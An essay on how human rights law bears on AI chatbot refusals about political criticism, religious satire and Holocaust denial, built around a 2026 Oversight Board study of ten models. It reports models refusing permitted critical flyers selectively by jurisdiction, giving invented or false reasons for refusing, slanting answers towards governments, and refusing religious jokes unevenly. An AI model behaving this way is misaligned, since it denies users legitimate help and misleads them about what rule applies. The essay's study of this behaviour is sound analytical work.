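Article 25 of the Covenant gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, to vote and to stand for election, as the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996) explains. These rights depend on freedom of expression, since people cannot choose sensibly between candidates they are not allowed to discuss. In its later comment on Article 19, the Committee says it is essential that citizens, candidates and elected representatives can freely communicate political information and ideas to each other. It lists pamphlets, posters and banners among the means of expression the Covenant protects.

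A government may never use Article 19(3) to silence people who advocate multi-party democracy, democratic principles or human rights. The Oversight Board also cites the general comment for the view that laws punishing criticism of the authorities are incompatible with the Covenant. A developer that refuses to criticise a king because his country forbids it therefore cannot use human rights law to justify the refusal, although it may have to obey that country's law.

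The UN Human Rights Committee accepts some restrictions on expression around elections. The right to vote is one of the "rights of others" in Article 19(3), so a state may protect voters from intimidation and coercion. But such rules must not impede political debate, including calls for a boycott where voting is voluntary. The Committee has also expressed concern about bans on door-to-door canvassing and limits on the number and type of written materials that people may distribute during a campaign.

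ICCPR Articles 19 and 20 bind states, and a model's refusal usually needs less justification than a ban or a deleted post. Still, a company that has promised to respect human rights should have stronger reasons for refusing to write a protest flyer than a rude birthday poem.

### How the Board tested the models

The Oversight Board wanted to know whether laws against criticising rulers affect what models write for people who live elsewhere. It chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

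In March 2026 it sent ten models seven requests about every target:

- two for critical material, namely a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick;
- three for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it;
- two involving violence, namely a reasoned argument that violence against the target was justified and a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing" such violence.

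The Board made each request five times, for a total of 14,000. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. Automated classifiers sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and their labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The Board used the programming interfaces that businesses use to build products, and switched off the optional safety filters of the two cloud services that hosted the models. Each model received a standard system prompt to be helpful and to follow the user's instructions exactly. The study therefore measured the underlying models and did not reproduce what someone would see in a chatbot app.

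### Who refused to write the flyers and poems

Refusal rates averaged 14% for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones, but they varied widely. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) highlights China, where the rate was 45%. Rates varied even more between models.

| Refusals to write critical flyers and poems | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
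| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Average of all ten models | 14% | 34% |

Judging from the ten-model averages, the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together averaged refusal rates of about 45% and 66%. Without them, the averages would fall to about 6% and 26%, and the gap would stay at 20 percentage points. But three of the ten models show practically no gap, so a different selection could have produced a much larger or smaller one.

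The Oversight Board also estimated the gap with a statistical model that accounts for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. The estimated odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions (confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, as expected from a comparison of ten jurisdictions.

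The gap appears in requests for flyers against named leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but only one of five against Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. In one of the Erdoğan refusals, it wrote that it could not make such material about "any political figure, regardless of country". A user who read that would reasonably believe that the model applied the same rule to every leader, which it evidently did not.

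Other models cited laws that did not apply to a user in Australia. Gemini 3 Pro refused a request for a flyer against the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Llama 4 Maverick said that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it refused. These reasons still matter for legality, because a user who receives a false explanation cannot tell what the rule is or how to object to it.

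Local law does not explain the whole pattern. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. Perhaps some models are cautious about any subject that is sensitive in Beijing, but the study was not designed to test this.

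### Opinions and violence

The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions. But when they answered, they were more likely to tell users to support the authorities in permissive jurisdictions, and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest in restrictive ones.

Much of the reluctance about protests seems to come from concern for safety. Of the 232 answers against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of the 145 answers against protesting in permissive ones. Answering "no" for this reason is a mistake because it mixes up whether protesting is dangerous with whether there are good reasons to do it. Someone can have excellent reasons to protest against the Saudi government and still be in danger if they do.

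Some answers were also suspiciously favourable to the authorities. DeepSeek-V3 took the Chinese authorities' side in all 60 of its answers about them. DeepSeek-R1 took the authorities' side in 84% of its answers about China, but in only 2% of those about Turkey. A one-sided answer can leave a user worse informed than an open refusal would.

The models refused requests involving violence most often, at rates of 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Six models refused more than 97% of them. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, the two models that had written every flyer and poem. Gemini 3 Flash produced a justification of violence in 46% of cases, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution, just war theory and tyrannicide. Grok 4 Fast did so in 18% of cases but was the most likely to write violent satire. It was also the only model with a clear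 gap between jurisdictions, refusing 89% of the violent requests about restrictive ones and 61% about permissive ones.

These refusals are easier to defend than the refusals of flyers, because the Oversight Board expects companies to remove posts that incite violence. But philosophers have argued for centuries about when people may overthrow a tyrant, and a student should be able to get the arguments on both sides. The wording of the limerick request also makes the results hard to interpret. A model might refuse to endorse an assassination but still write about voters throwing tomatoes at a minister, and the study cannot distinguish these cases.

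### How much weight the study can bear

The study tested only one wording of each request, in one language and from one country. The model that the Oversight Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 was version 4.5, from September 2025, and developers have since replaced several of the models tested. Readers therefore cannot infer from the results what a particular chatbot will refuse today.

The published report contains some mistakes. Its table on Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the text, this model refused no critical request anywhere. The rows for the Gemini and DeepSeek models appear to be swapped, as do those for the two GPT models. This does not affect the main averages, but the percentages in the text are safer to use for comparing individual models.

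Another reason for caution is that Meta funds the Board and made one of the ten models. The Board says that it commissioned an independent review from Duco Advisors, an advisory firm, and that Meta had no role in the research. The results were also unfavourable to Meta, because Llama 4 Maverick refused nearly a third of critical requests about restrictive jurisdictions but none about permissive ones.

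The companies have said almost nothing about the findings. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reported for the Associated Press that several AI companies had not immediately replied to its questions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that four weeks later Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

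The cause of the refusals remains unknown. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, goes a little further than the report he worked on, calling it the "clear implication" that the models are "somehow" reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries. "Somehow" could mean that a government asked for the refusals, that a company was worried about liability, or that a model learned from news reports that people go to prison for insulting the Thai king. A government that asked for the refusals would be violating Article 19, but if a model learned them by accident, the company would have a fault to correct.

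A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 offers some support for the training-data explanation. According to Osmonbekov, the researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents in a public dataset that developers use to train language models, and signs that commercial models had absorbed phrases from state-coordinated media. After they trained an older Meta model on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. When they put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

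The *Nature* researchers measured how favourable the answers were, not how often models refused, so their study did not replicate the Board's. The effect they found was also strongest outside English, the only language the Board used, so something else probably contributes to the refusals in English. The Oversight Board suspects that the more consistent behaviour comes from later training, when developers teach a model what to decline.

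### What the Board wants developers to do

The Oversight Board asks developers to:

- disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to deployment, and explain how they responded;
- publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law;
- tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and name the jurisdiction and the restriction;
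- look for restrictive norms that a model has learned unintentionally, and correct them;
- explain their approach to safety to the businesses that build on their models.

The recommendation about notices will be hard to carry out. A developer can tell users about a restriction it chose, but it may not know why its model refuses flyers against one king and writes them against another. If the developer lets the model explain its refusals, users will get the same invented policies the Board complained about. A separate message from the developer would be more reliable, though it could cover only restrictions the developer knows about.

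Correcting unintended refusals is more practical, and a developer can start by repeating the Board's method. It can make the same request about fifty leaders, compare the refusal rates and retrain the model where they differ without good reason. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School whom Tang interviewed, recommends running such audits in several languages. He also suggests that developers not treat thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent sources.

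### Giving an opinion and helping users express theirs

Someone who asks whether to support the Japanese government wants the model's opinion, whereas a request for a flyer comes from someone who has already formed an opinion and wants help expressing it.

The user loses little when a model declines to give a verdict, because a bare "yes" or "no" contains hardly any information. The model can instead describe what the government has done, what its critics object to and how its supporters reply. The Oversight Board counted such balanced answers as refusals if they did not end in a yes or no, so its 41% refusal figure overstates how often users got nothing useful.

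Developers also have a good reason to avoid verdicts, since a model that leans towards one party could influence a very large number of voters the same way. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. xAI says it aims to maximise the user's control, and Grok 4 Fast almost always gave an opinion when asked. Article 19 allows either policy. It would be hard to justify a model that judges some governments freely but declines to judge others, or one that consistently favours a particular government without the developer disclosing it.

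Even-handedness is a poor reason for refusing to write the flyer. Flyers are usually one-sided, and readers will attribute this one to the protesters who hand it out. The model can stay neutral by helping both sides on the same terms, so if it writes a flyer against the Thai king, it should also write one in his defence. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic has reported a score of 94% on its own test of even-handedness, but a model with a high overall score can still treat two kings very differently.

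The user's safety is a better reason for refusing. A protester who distributes a flyer against the king in Bangkok may face prosecution, and some of the models' refusals mentioned such dangers. The danger is remote for most users in Brisbane, although exiles there may have relatives at home who could be at risk. Even in Bangkok, a warning would usually be better than a refusal. The model could explain the law, suggest leaving out names and contact details, and let the user decide. Many dissidents already know and accept the risk, and a refusal without an explanation does little to inform those who don't know about it.

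Developers may also cite their own terms of use. All six companies in the study tell users not to break local laws. Taken literally, these terms mean that a Thai user who asks for a flyer against the king also breaks the company's rules, and that the company helps enforce the lèse-majesté law. Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles points to a narrower response, in which the company refuses such requests only from users in Thailand and tells them which law is the reason.

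### Refusing every question about an election

Suppose a developer makes its general-purpose chatbot decline all questions about parties, candidates and voting for three months before an election and refer users to a search engine. The rule treats every party alike and the chatbot refuses openly, so the rule avoids the worst features of the flyer refusals. If the company claims to follow Article 19, the rule must still pass the three-part test.

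To meet the legality requirement, the company would have to publish the rule, including the dates and countries it covers. It would also have to define what counts as a question about the election, which is harder. If hospital waiting times become a campaign issue, a filter might block a patient who asks how long people wait for a hip operation. It might also block a pupil writing about the elections of 1932.

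Protecting the right to vote could be a legitimate aim for the rule. Avoiding bad publicity would not be enough, nor would accuracy by itself, so the developer has to identify the harm an error would cause. A wrong polling date can cause someone to miss the vote, which is a specific and serious harm. A clumsy summary of a party's pension policy does much less damage, and the user can check it against the manifesto.

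A blanket refusal will usually fail the necessity test, because different questions call for different measures. For dates, registration and polling places, the model can quote the electoral authority and link to its page. It can summarise a manifesto and cite the passages it used. On election night, it can decline to name a winner until officials have announced one.

Sourced answers can be wrong, because a model can misread the page it cites and many users will not check. The company should therefore test the model on a sample of real questions, in every language the service supports, and publish the error rates. If the model still sends too many people to the wrong polling station, the company has a good case for refusing that type of question and giving only the link. Those errors would not justify refusing to explain what a candidate has said about housing.

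Fear of appearing biased is probably a strong motive for keeping a chatbot out of elections. This motive may get stronger in the US, where the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert points out that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical, and thinks the Board's findings deserve more attention. A company might decide that refusing to discuss elections is the safest way to avoid such accusations, but refusals do not affect all candidates equally. Voters already know the president and can learn about a large party from its advertising, whereas a new candidate depends more on people who look for information.

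Manipulation is a more serious concern, given the evidence that conversations with AI can change people's views on policy. A blanket refusal reduces this risk, but it also stops voters with sincere questions. The developer can act against manipulative campaigns more directly by refusing to write posts in the names of invented voters and by looking for accounts that request them in bulk. Realistic fake videos of candidates need separate rules.

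A company's claim that it simply does not offer politics is less convincing for a chatbot that discusses divorce, physics and medical problems than for a recipe assistant. But when the refusal is temporary and openly stated, and users can easily turn to a search engine, most lose only a little time. The rule would still be disproportionate, but it would do less harm than a model that helps critics of some leaders and refuses critics of others without disclosing the difference.

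A narrower rule can also block legitimate political speech. A model trained to "protect elections" may refuse to write a leaflet urging people to boycott a voluntary referendum because the request resembles voter suppression. The Human Rights Committee treats such a call as part of political debate, so the model should write the leaflet, but it should refuse to write one that gives the wrong polling day.

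## Is offence to a religion a ground for refusal?

Human rights standards do not support refusing a request only because the answer would offend believers. A developer may still want its model to avoid mocking religions, as it avoids elections, because many people care deeply about the subject and some will complain. The standards support refusal when the text would incite hatred of believers or put a particular person in danger.

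### Criticising a belief and attacking believers

In paragraph 48 of General Comment 34 (2011), the Human Rights Committee states that bans on showing disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, are incompatible with the ICCPR unless they fall within Article 20(2). Even then, they must pass the three-part test and may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers. A state may not use such bans to punish criticism of religious leaders or comments on religious doctrine.

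The Rabat Plan recommends that states repeal their blasphemy laws because these stifle religious freedom and healthy debate about religion. In *Taking Stock of the Impact of the Rabat Plan of Action*, Parmar (2018) calls the plan perhaps the most prominent non-binding international text against such laws. According to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024), the UN Secretary-General has since reaffirmed that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights.

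A law protecting religion could harm religious freedom because religions contradict each other. Christianity teaches that Jesus is the son of God and Islam denies it, so a believer who preaches either view contradicts the other religion. Temperman and Koltay point out in *Blasphemy and Freedom of Expression* that freedom of religion includes the right to manifest beliefs that other people consider blasphemous.

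If a former Muslim asks for a comic monologue that ridicules the idea of an angel dictating the Quran, the model should write it, although many Muslims would find it deeply offensive. If another user asks for a post that urges landlords in Leicester to turn away Muslim tenants by claiming their faith makes them dangerous, the model should refuse, because the post calls for discrimination against people based on their religion.

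Criticism of a religion is harder to distinguish from hostility towards its followers when a user names the religion but means the people. "Islam encourages violence" is a claim about doctrine, and an essay can argue for or against it from scripture and history. "Islam out of Bradford" is aimed at Muslims, because only people can be driven out of a town. A model can consider whether the text is meant to make readers reject a belief or treat the people who hold it worse.

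### The case for protecting religions

From 1999, the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, sponsored UN resolutions against "defamation of religions". Its best argument was that contempt for a religion spreads to its followers, especially where they are a minority. The argument has some merit, and the majority in the Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* decision accepted a similar one about repeated caricatures. But those caricatures depicted Black people, whereas a ban on defaming religions protects doctrines. Governments can also use such a ban against dissenters and minority faiths.

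In March 2011 the Human Rights Council adopted a compromise, resolution 16/18, without a vote. The resolution dropped the concept of defamation of religions and addressed intolerance, discrimination and violence against people because of their religion or belief. It recommended education, dialogue and public condemnation by officials, and the only speech it called on states to criminalise was incitement to imminent violence. It did not change states' duty under Article 20(2), which also covers incitement to discrimination and hostility.

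The consensus broke down after a man burned pages of the Quran outside a Stockholm mosque in June 2023. On 12 July the Council adopted resolution 53/1 by 28 votes to 12, with seven abstentions. The resolution condemned desecrating the Quran as a manifestation of religious hatred and called on states to prosecute religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Council's EU members voted against it. Taken literally, the call to prosecute stays within Article 20(2). States disagreed about whether burning a holy book is itself hatred of believers. It can be, for example when someone burns it in front of worshippers and urges a crowd to attack them, but the burning alone does not establish incitement.

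European human rights law gives states more room to protect religious feelings. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), a woman suggested at seminars on Islam that Muhammad was a paedophile because of his marriage to Aisha. The Austrian courts fined her €480 for disparaging religious doctrines. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of her freedom of expression, accepting that she had gone beyond objective debate and that Austria could act to preserve religious peace. The judgment continued an older line of cases in which the Court upheld Austrian, British and Turkish laws in the name of believers' feelings. Religion Dispatches' *United Nations Affirms the Human Right to Blaspheme* contrasts those earlier rulings with General Comment 34.

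*E.S. v. Austria* gives a developer little reason to adopt a general rule against insulting religions. The Court deferred to Austria on the assumption that national authorities know what threatens peace in their own country, and a developer can't claim that knowledge about every country where its model is available. A model asked about Aisha's age at marriage should explain what the early Islamic sources report and why some scholars dispute those reports.

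### When an accusation of blasphemy is the danger

An accusation of blasphemy can also expose the accused to violence. In January 2024, an Instagram user posted a six-second clip of a candidate in Pakistan's upcoming election who had said that "the person after God is Nawaz Sharif", a former prime minister. The user's caption accused the candidate of "crossing all limits of kufr", or unbelief. According to the Oversight Board's *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy* (2024), Meta's reviewers repeatedly left the post up, and the company removed it only after an automated system flagged it as likely to go viral. By then it had about 48,000 views and 14,000 shares.

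The Board upheld the removal to protect the candidate's rights to life, liberty and security. It repeated that protecting people from offence is not a legitimate aim. In Pakistan, blasphemy can carry the death penalty, and mobs have killed people accused of it before any court heard their case. In 2011, a bodyguard murdered Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, who had advocated repealing the blasphemy laws. The Board found the six Rabat factors instructive. The user had few followers and no particular authority, but the accusation had spread widely, and the context made imminent harm likely.

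The decision is convincing on danger but weaker on legality. Meta had removed the post under a rule against "outing" members of at-risk groups, but the inclusion of people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan was specified only in its internal guidance. The Board found that the public rule did not clearly cover the post, yet upheld the removal because it served the policy's purpose of preventing offline harm. A state could hardly defend a punishment by citing a law's purpose when the law did not clearly cover the act. The Board recommended a public rule against accusing identifiable people of blasphemy where blasphemy is a crime or the accusation puts them at serious risk.

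A model should therefore refuse to write a caption accusing a named Pakistani candidate of blasphemy, even if the user sincerely believes the charge. It can offer to criticise the candidate's flattery of Sharif as servile, which makes the political point without the religious accusation. It should also be careful if asked whether the candidate's words were blasphemous, because the user could post a "yes" as if it came from an expert.

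Mentioning blasphemy is not dangerous in itself. The Board warned Meta against removing posts that discuss blasphemy or defend someone accused of it, and noted that other users had shared the same clip to argue that it took the speech out of context. A model should help those users, and a journalist who wants to report on the case. In most circumstances, writing a column that calls an English bishop's sermon blasphemous would not endanger anyone either.

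### Do models treat religions equally?

The Human Rights Committee's rule against favouring one religion is awkward for developers because people often complain that chatbots protect Islam more than Christianity. Why Evolution Is True's *The “progressive” biases of ChatGPT* (2026) includes the claim that ChatGPT will readily write a satirical poem about Jesus but not about Muhammad, but it reports no systematic test.

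*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models refuse requests for jokes about believers. The study used 80 requests, some friendly and some malicious, and swapped the identities of the joke's teller and target. On average, four models refused 73% of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60% when the roles were reversed. The largest religious gap was between atheists and Jews. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an atheist's jokes about Jews 31 percentage points more often than a Jew's jokes about atheists. The gap was 25 points for DeepSeek's model and about 4 for Grok 4.

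The models also allowed more jokes when people were joking about their own group. Claude's refusal rate for jokes about Muslims fell by 36 points when the request identified the speaker as Muslim. Some of this difference is sensible, since self-mockery is less likely to express hatred. But anyone can claim to be Muslim, and a Christian comedian should not have to do so to get help with a gentle joke about Ramadan.

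*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested three models with 800 templates for openly hostile requests, such as ones for text arguing that a group is unworthy of jobs or education. The targets varied and included ten religious groups. All three models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for Christians and atheists. The remedy here is to refuse such requests more consistently, because a text urging employers to reject Taoists is no more acceptable than one urging them to reject Jews.

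Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and both concerned believers, so they cannot confirm the complaint about satire of Muhammad. The evidence on images is anecdotal and mixed. Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* reports that the American activist said Grok had refused her request, citing Islam as the reason. But The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reports that Grok's then-new image tool produced a picture of Muhammad holding a bomb.

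Other research doesn't show that models simply favour Islam. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) summarises studies in which models associated Islam with violence, and one in which Christianity usually won simulated debates between religions. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) describes tests of 14 models by a group of religiously affiliated universities. A model can refuse jokes about Muslims and still describe Islam unfavourably when asked for advice.

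Unequal treatment is sometimes appropriate, but *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) notes that researchers still need a way to tell when it is. A developer could begin by asking the model, for each of ten religions, to write a satirical poem about the central figure and an essay disputing the main miracle. If the model refuses only the requests about Muhammad, the developer should have to give a reason other than offence. The likely reason is fear that someone might be harmed.

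### Turkey's order against Grok

Governments can also present offence as a threat to public order. Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked some of Grok's posts on 9 July 2025, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* reports that the prosecutor complained of offensive statements about Atatürk, "our President, and our Prophet".

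Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the order covered some content and that a minister said a total ban had not yet been imposed, so Bianet seems to be wrong in describing it as a nationwide ban on Grok. The authorities cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor, told reporters that the authorities had identified about 50 posts and that the court acted to "protect public order". Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* adds national security as a ground.

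Protecting public order or national security is a legitimate aim under Article 19(3), but sparing believers' feelings is not. Turkey would therefore have to show what disorder each post threatened to cause, and the press reports describe no such threat. The court could have blocked any posts that urged violence against a religious group.

Other orders suggest that these grounds are easily extended to posts that have nothing to do with religion. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes four other cases between February 2025 and August 2026. The posts concerned allegations about officials and institutions, such as favouritism in hiring and fake diplomas. Four of the posts were blocked in February 2025, so the July order was probably not the first against Grok, although many reports said it was. In September 2025 a court ordered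 Grok's whole account blocked, but X had not complied. That order is especially hard to reconcile with the Human Rights Committee's view that restrictions should target specific content.

### When users or others could be harmed

The best argument for refusing requests for blasphemous content is that people can be imprisoned or killed over it. In March 2024, a Pakistani court sentenced a 22-year-old student to death for allegedly sending derogatory images of Muhammad on WhatsApp. In August 2023, mobs burned churches and damaged nearby houses after an accusation of blasphemy against two parishioners. Protecting life is a legitimate aim, so the question is which measure is necessary to achieve it.

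When only the user is in danger, a warning is usually enough, as with the flyer against the Thai king. The model should give the warning before it writes anything, because a saved conversation could itself become evidence. A warning does less to protect neighbours who never agreed to the risk. If a user in Lahore asks for a fake post insulting the Prophet under a Christian neighbour's name, the model should refuse, wherever the user claims to be. But an essay questioning a miracle does not put a neighbour in comparable danger when one person reads it at home.

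Local restriction is a more intrusive option. Meta reported restricting more than 2,500 posts in Pakistan in the second half of 2023 after the telecommunications authority flagged them for allegedly breaking local laws, including those on blasphemy. A developer facing a binding order could restrict certain answers in the same way, but it should keep the restriction as narrow as the law allows. A broad filter would most affect people the law already threatens, such as Ahmadis who want to explain their own beliefs, and could also block debate about reform. The Clooney Foundation for Justice's *Pakistan Blasphemy Report September 2024* (2024) notes that even proposing to amend the law can lead to a blasphemy accusation or mob violence.

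Worldwide refusal is the hardest measure to justify. It withholds satire from a user in Brazil because of a danger in Pakistan, although a warning or a local limit could address much of that danger. The developer must also decide whose blasphemy law the model should follow. Media Defence reports that Indonesia prohibits promoting atheism or any religion outside the six it recognises. If a developer applied that rule everywhere, a philosophy student in Toronto could not get help with an argument for atheism.

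A developer might reply that text and images cross borders. After a Danish newspaper published cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, people died in riots in several countries. The objection is serious, but the Rabat test concerns a speaker who incites an audience against a group, not opponents who turn violent because the speech offends them. If threats from such opponents justified a permanent worldwide refusal, the people most willing to use violence would decide what everyone else could read. A credible threat to particular people could justify temporarily limiting the material that provokes it, but only if doing so would make them safer.

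Models may also have learned the restrictions in blasphemy laws from their training data, as they may have with laws against criticising rulers. The Oversight Board's 2026 study did not test requests about religion, but a developer could use its method to compare refusals to criticise religious leaders in Pakistan and in Canada.

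## What do the standards say about Holocaust denial?

The Human Rights Committee has taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. In 1996 it accepted a Holocaust denier's conviction, but in 2011 it declared laws that punish opinions about historical facts incompatible with the Covenant. Laws against Holocaust denial resemble blasphemy laws in that both punish people for rejecting what others regard as beyond dispute. However, the Holocaust, Nazi Germany's murder of about six million Jews, is a documented fact, and people who deny it usually imply that the survivors are lying.

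### The conviction of Robert Faurisson

France's Gayssot Act of July 1990 made it a crime to contest the crimes against humanity for which the Nuremberg tribunal had tried Nazi leaders. Two months later, a magazine published an interview with Robert Faurisson, a literature professor in Lyon. He referred to "the magic gas chamber" and called the gas chambers a myth and a dishonest fabrication. A Paris court convicted him and the magazine's editor.

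In *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Faurisson's conviction passed the three-part test. The Gayssot Act provided the legal basis. The aim was to protect the rights of others, because Faurisson's statements could strengthen antisemitic feeling and Jews in France had a right to live without fear of "an atmosphere of anti-semitism". On necessity, the Committee noted that a French minister had called denial the principal vehicle for antisemitism, and said it had seen no argument undermining France's position. This reasoning was generous to France, because the Committee more or less left Faurisson to disprove the threat, whereas under the later general comment the state has to prove it.

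The Committee also warned that the Act could lead to violations in other cases. Nobody dissented, but seven members wrote or joined separate opinions, and most of them were uneasy about the law. (Thomas Buergenthal, who had survived Auschwitz, took no part in the case.)

Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer, joined by Eckart Klein, thought the Act was so broad that it seemed to ban genuine research, since it applied regardless of the author's intent or the likely effect of the words. They accepted the conviction because the French courts had looked closely at Faurisson's statements, which singled out Jewish historians and implied that Jews had invented the gas chambers for their own purposes. The three members conceded that these statements were not clearly incitement under Article 20(2), but argued that a narrow incitement law can miss people who present hatred as scholarship. Rajsoomer Lallah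 would have upheld the conviction under Article 20(2). Prafullachandra Bhagwati said that a law against merely denying a historical event would breach the Covenant.

### Can the two positions be reconciled?

Paragraph 49 of General Comment 34 addresses what the Committee calls memory laws, or "laws that penalize the expression of opinions about historical facts" (quoted in UN News, 2011). The Covenant does not permit a general ban on mistaken opinions about the past, but the paragraph allows restrictions that satisfy Article 19(3) or that Article 20 requires. The Committee cites *Faurisson* in a footnote to the paragraph but does not say there whether the decision still stands.

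The two positions are compatible if a state may punish attacks on Jews but not errors about history. Someone who misreads a population table and concludes that fewer people died has made a mistake that the law must tolerate. De Baets (2017), in *UN Human Rights Committee's View of the Past*, lists a "right to err" among the principles he finds in the Committee's work. Someone who says that Jews invented the story of the gas chambers to extract money is accusing a whole people of fraud, and a state may punish that if it can show that punishment is necessary.

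Some experts see no remaining conflict between the general comment and *Faurisson*. In the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024), a minority cites Michael O'Flaherty, the general comment's lead drafter, as confirming that the comment effectively overruled *Faurisson*. The minority also points out that the UN committee on racial discrimination wants states to ban genocide denial only when it clearly incites racial violence or hatred.

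The reconciliation supports the result in *Faurisson* better than it supports the Committee's reasoning. The Committee relied on an atmosphere of antisemitism, which is a much looser standard than a direct and immediate connection between words and a threat. Today, a state whose only evidence was a minister's opinion should probably lose, even if the speaker were as hostile as Faurisson.

### The European Court's presumption

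The European Court of Human Rights gives deniers less protection. Article 17 of the European Convention prevents people from using its rights to destroy the rights of others, and the Court has often rejected deniers' complaints on that ground. In *Faurisson*, France made a similar argument based on Article 5 of the Covenant, but the Committee applied the three-part test instead.

In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), a far-right member of a regional parliament had referred in a speech there to "the so-called Holocaust" and said that people exploited it for political and commercial purposes. The Court rejected his free-speech complaint as manifestly ill-founded. But in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it ruled by ten votes to seven for a Turkish politician whom Switzerland had convicted for calling the Armenian genocide an international lie. He had not called for hatred of Armenians, and Switzerland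 had no strong historical connection with the events of 1915. The Court said that in countries that experienced Nazi crimes, Holocaust denial always implies antisemitism, even when it is presented as research.

That presumption makes sense for a speech in a German parliament but is harder to apply to a chatbot with users in Berlin, Yerevan and Jakarta. It also gives Armenians less protection, for a reason that has little to do with how badly denial hurts them.

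UN General Assembly resolution 76/250, adopted by consensus in January 2022, treats Holocaust denial as a form of antisemitism and urges social media companies to take active measures against denial and distortion. The resolution gives companies some support for acting against denial, but because it is a political recommendation, it does not settle whether a state may punish denial.

### The Squidward meme

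The Oversight Board's case concerned a September 2020 Instagram post, a meme in which Squidward, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, presented "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". According to the meme, population figures ruled out six million deaths, the chimneys at Auschwitz dated from after the war, and wartime leaders had not acknowledged the Holocaust in their memoirs.

Meta banned Holocaust denial about five weeks after the post appeared. Users reported the post six times, twice after the ban. Human reviewers assessed it twice and left it up both times, most recently in May 2023. A user who had reported it then appealed, and Meta automatically closed the appeal under a policy left over from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta removed the post only after the Board chose the case. Meta could not tell the Board how well it enforced the ban because reviewers recorded such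 posts only as hate speech.

The user who posted the meme claimed to be a comedian parodying the far right. The Board found none of the exaggeration expected in satire, and the user had told critics in the comments that the claims were "real history".

A majority of the Board accepted Meta's ban, but for different reasons. Some members relied on *Faurisson*. Others doubted that it was still good law and relied instead on the Board's view in *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* that a company may set stricter rules than a state. The majority noted that Meta's rule had exceptions for condemning denial, raising awareness and satire, and thought that labels would not protect Jews as well as removal. The minority replied that Meta had never publicly shown that removal worked better. If Meta could not show this, the minority wanted it to admit that its rules departed from UN standards.

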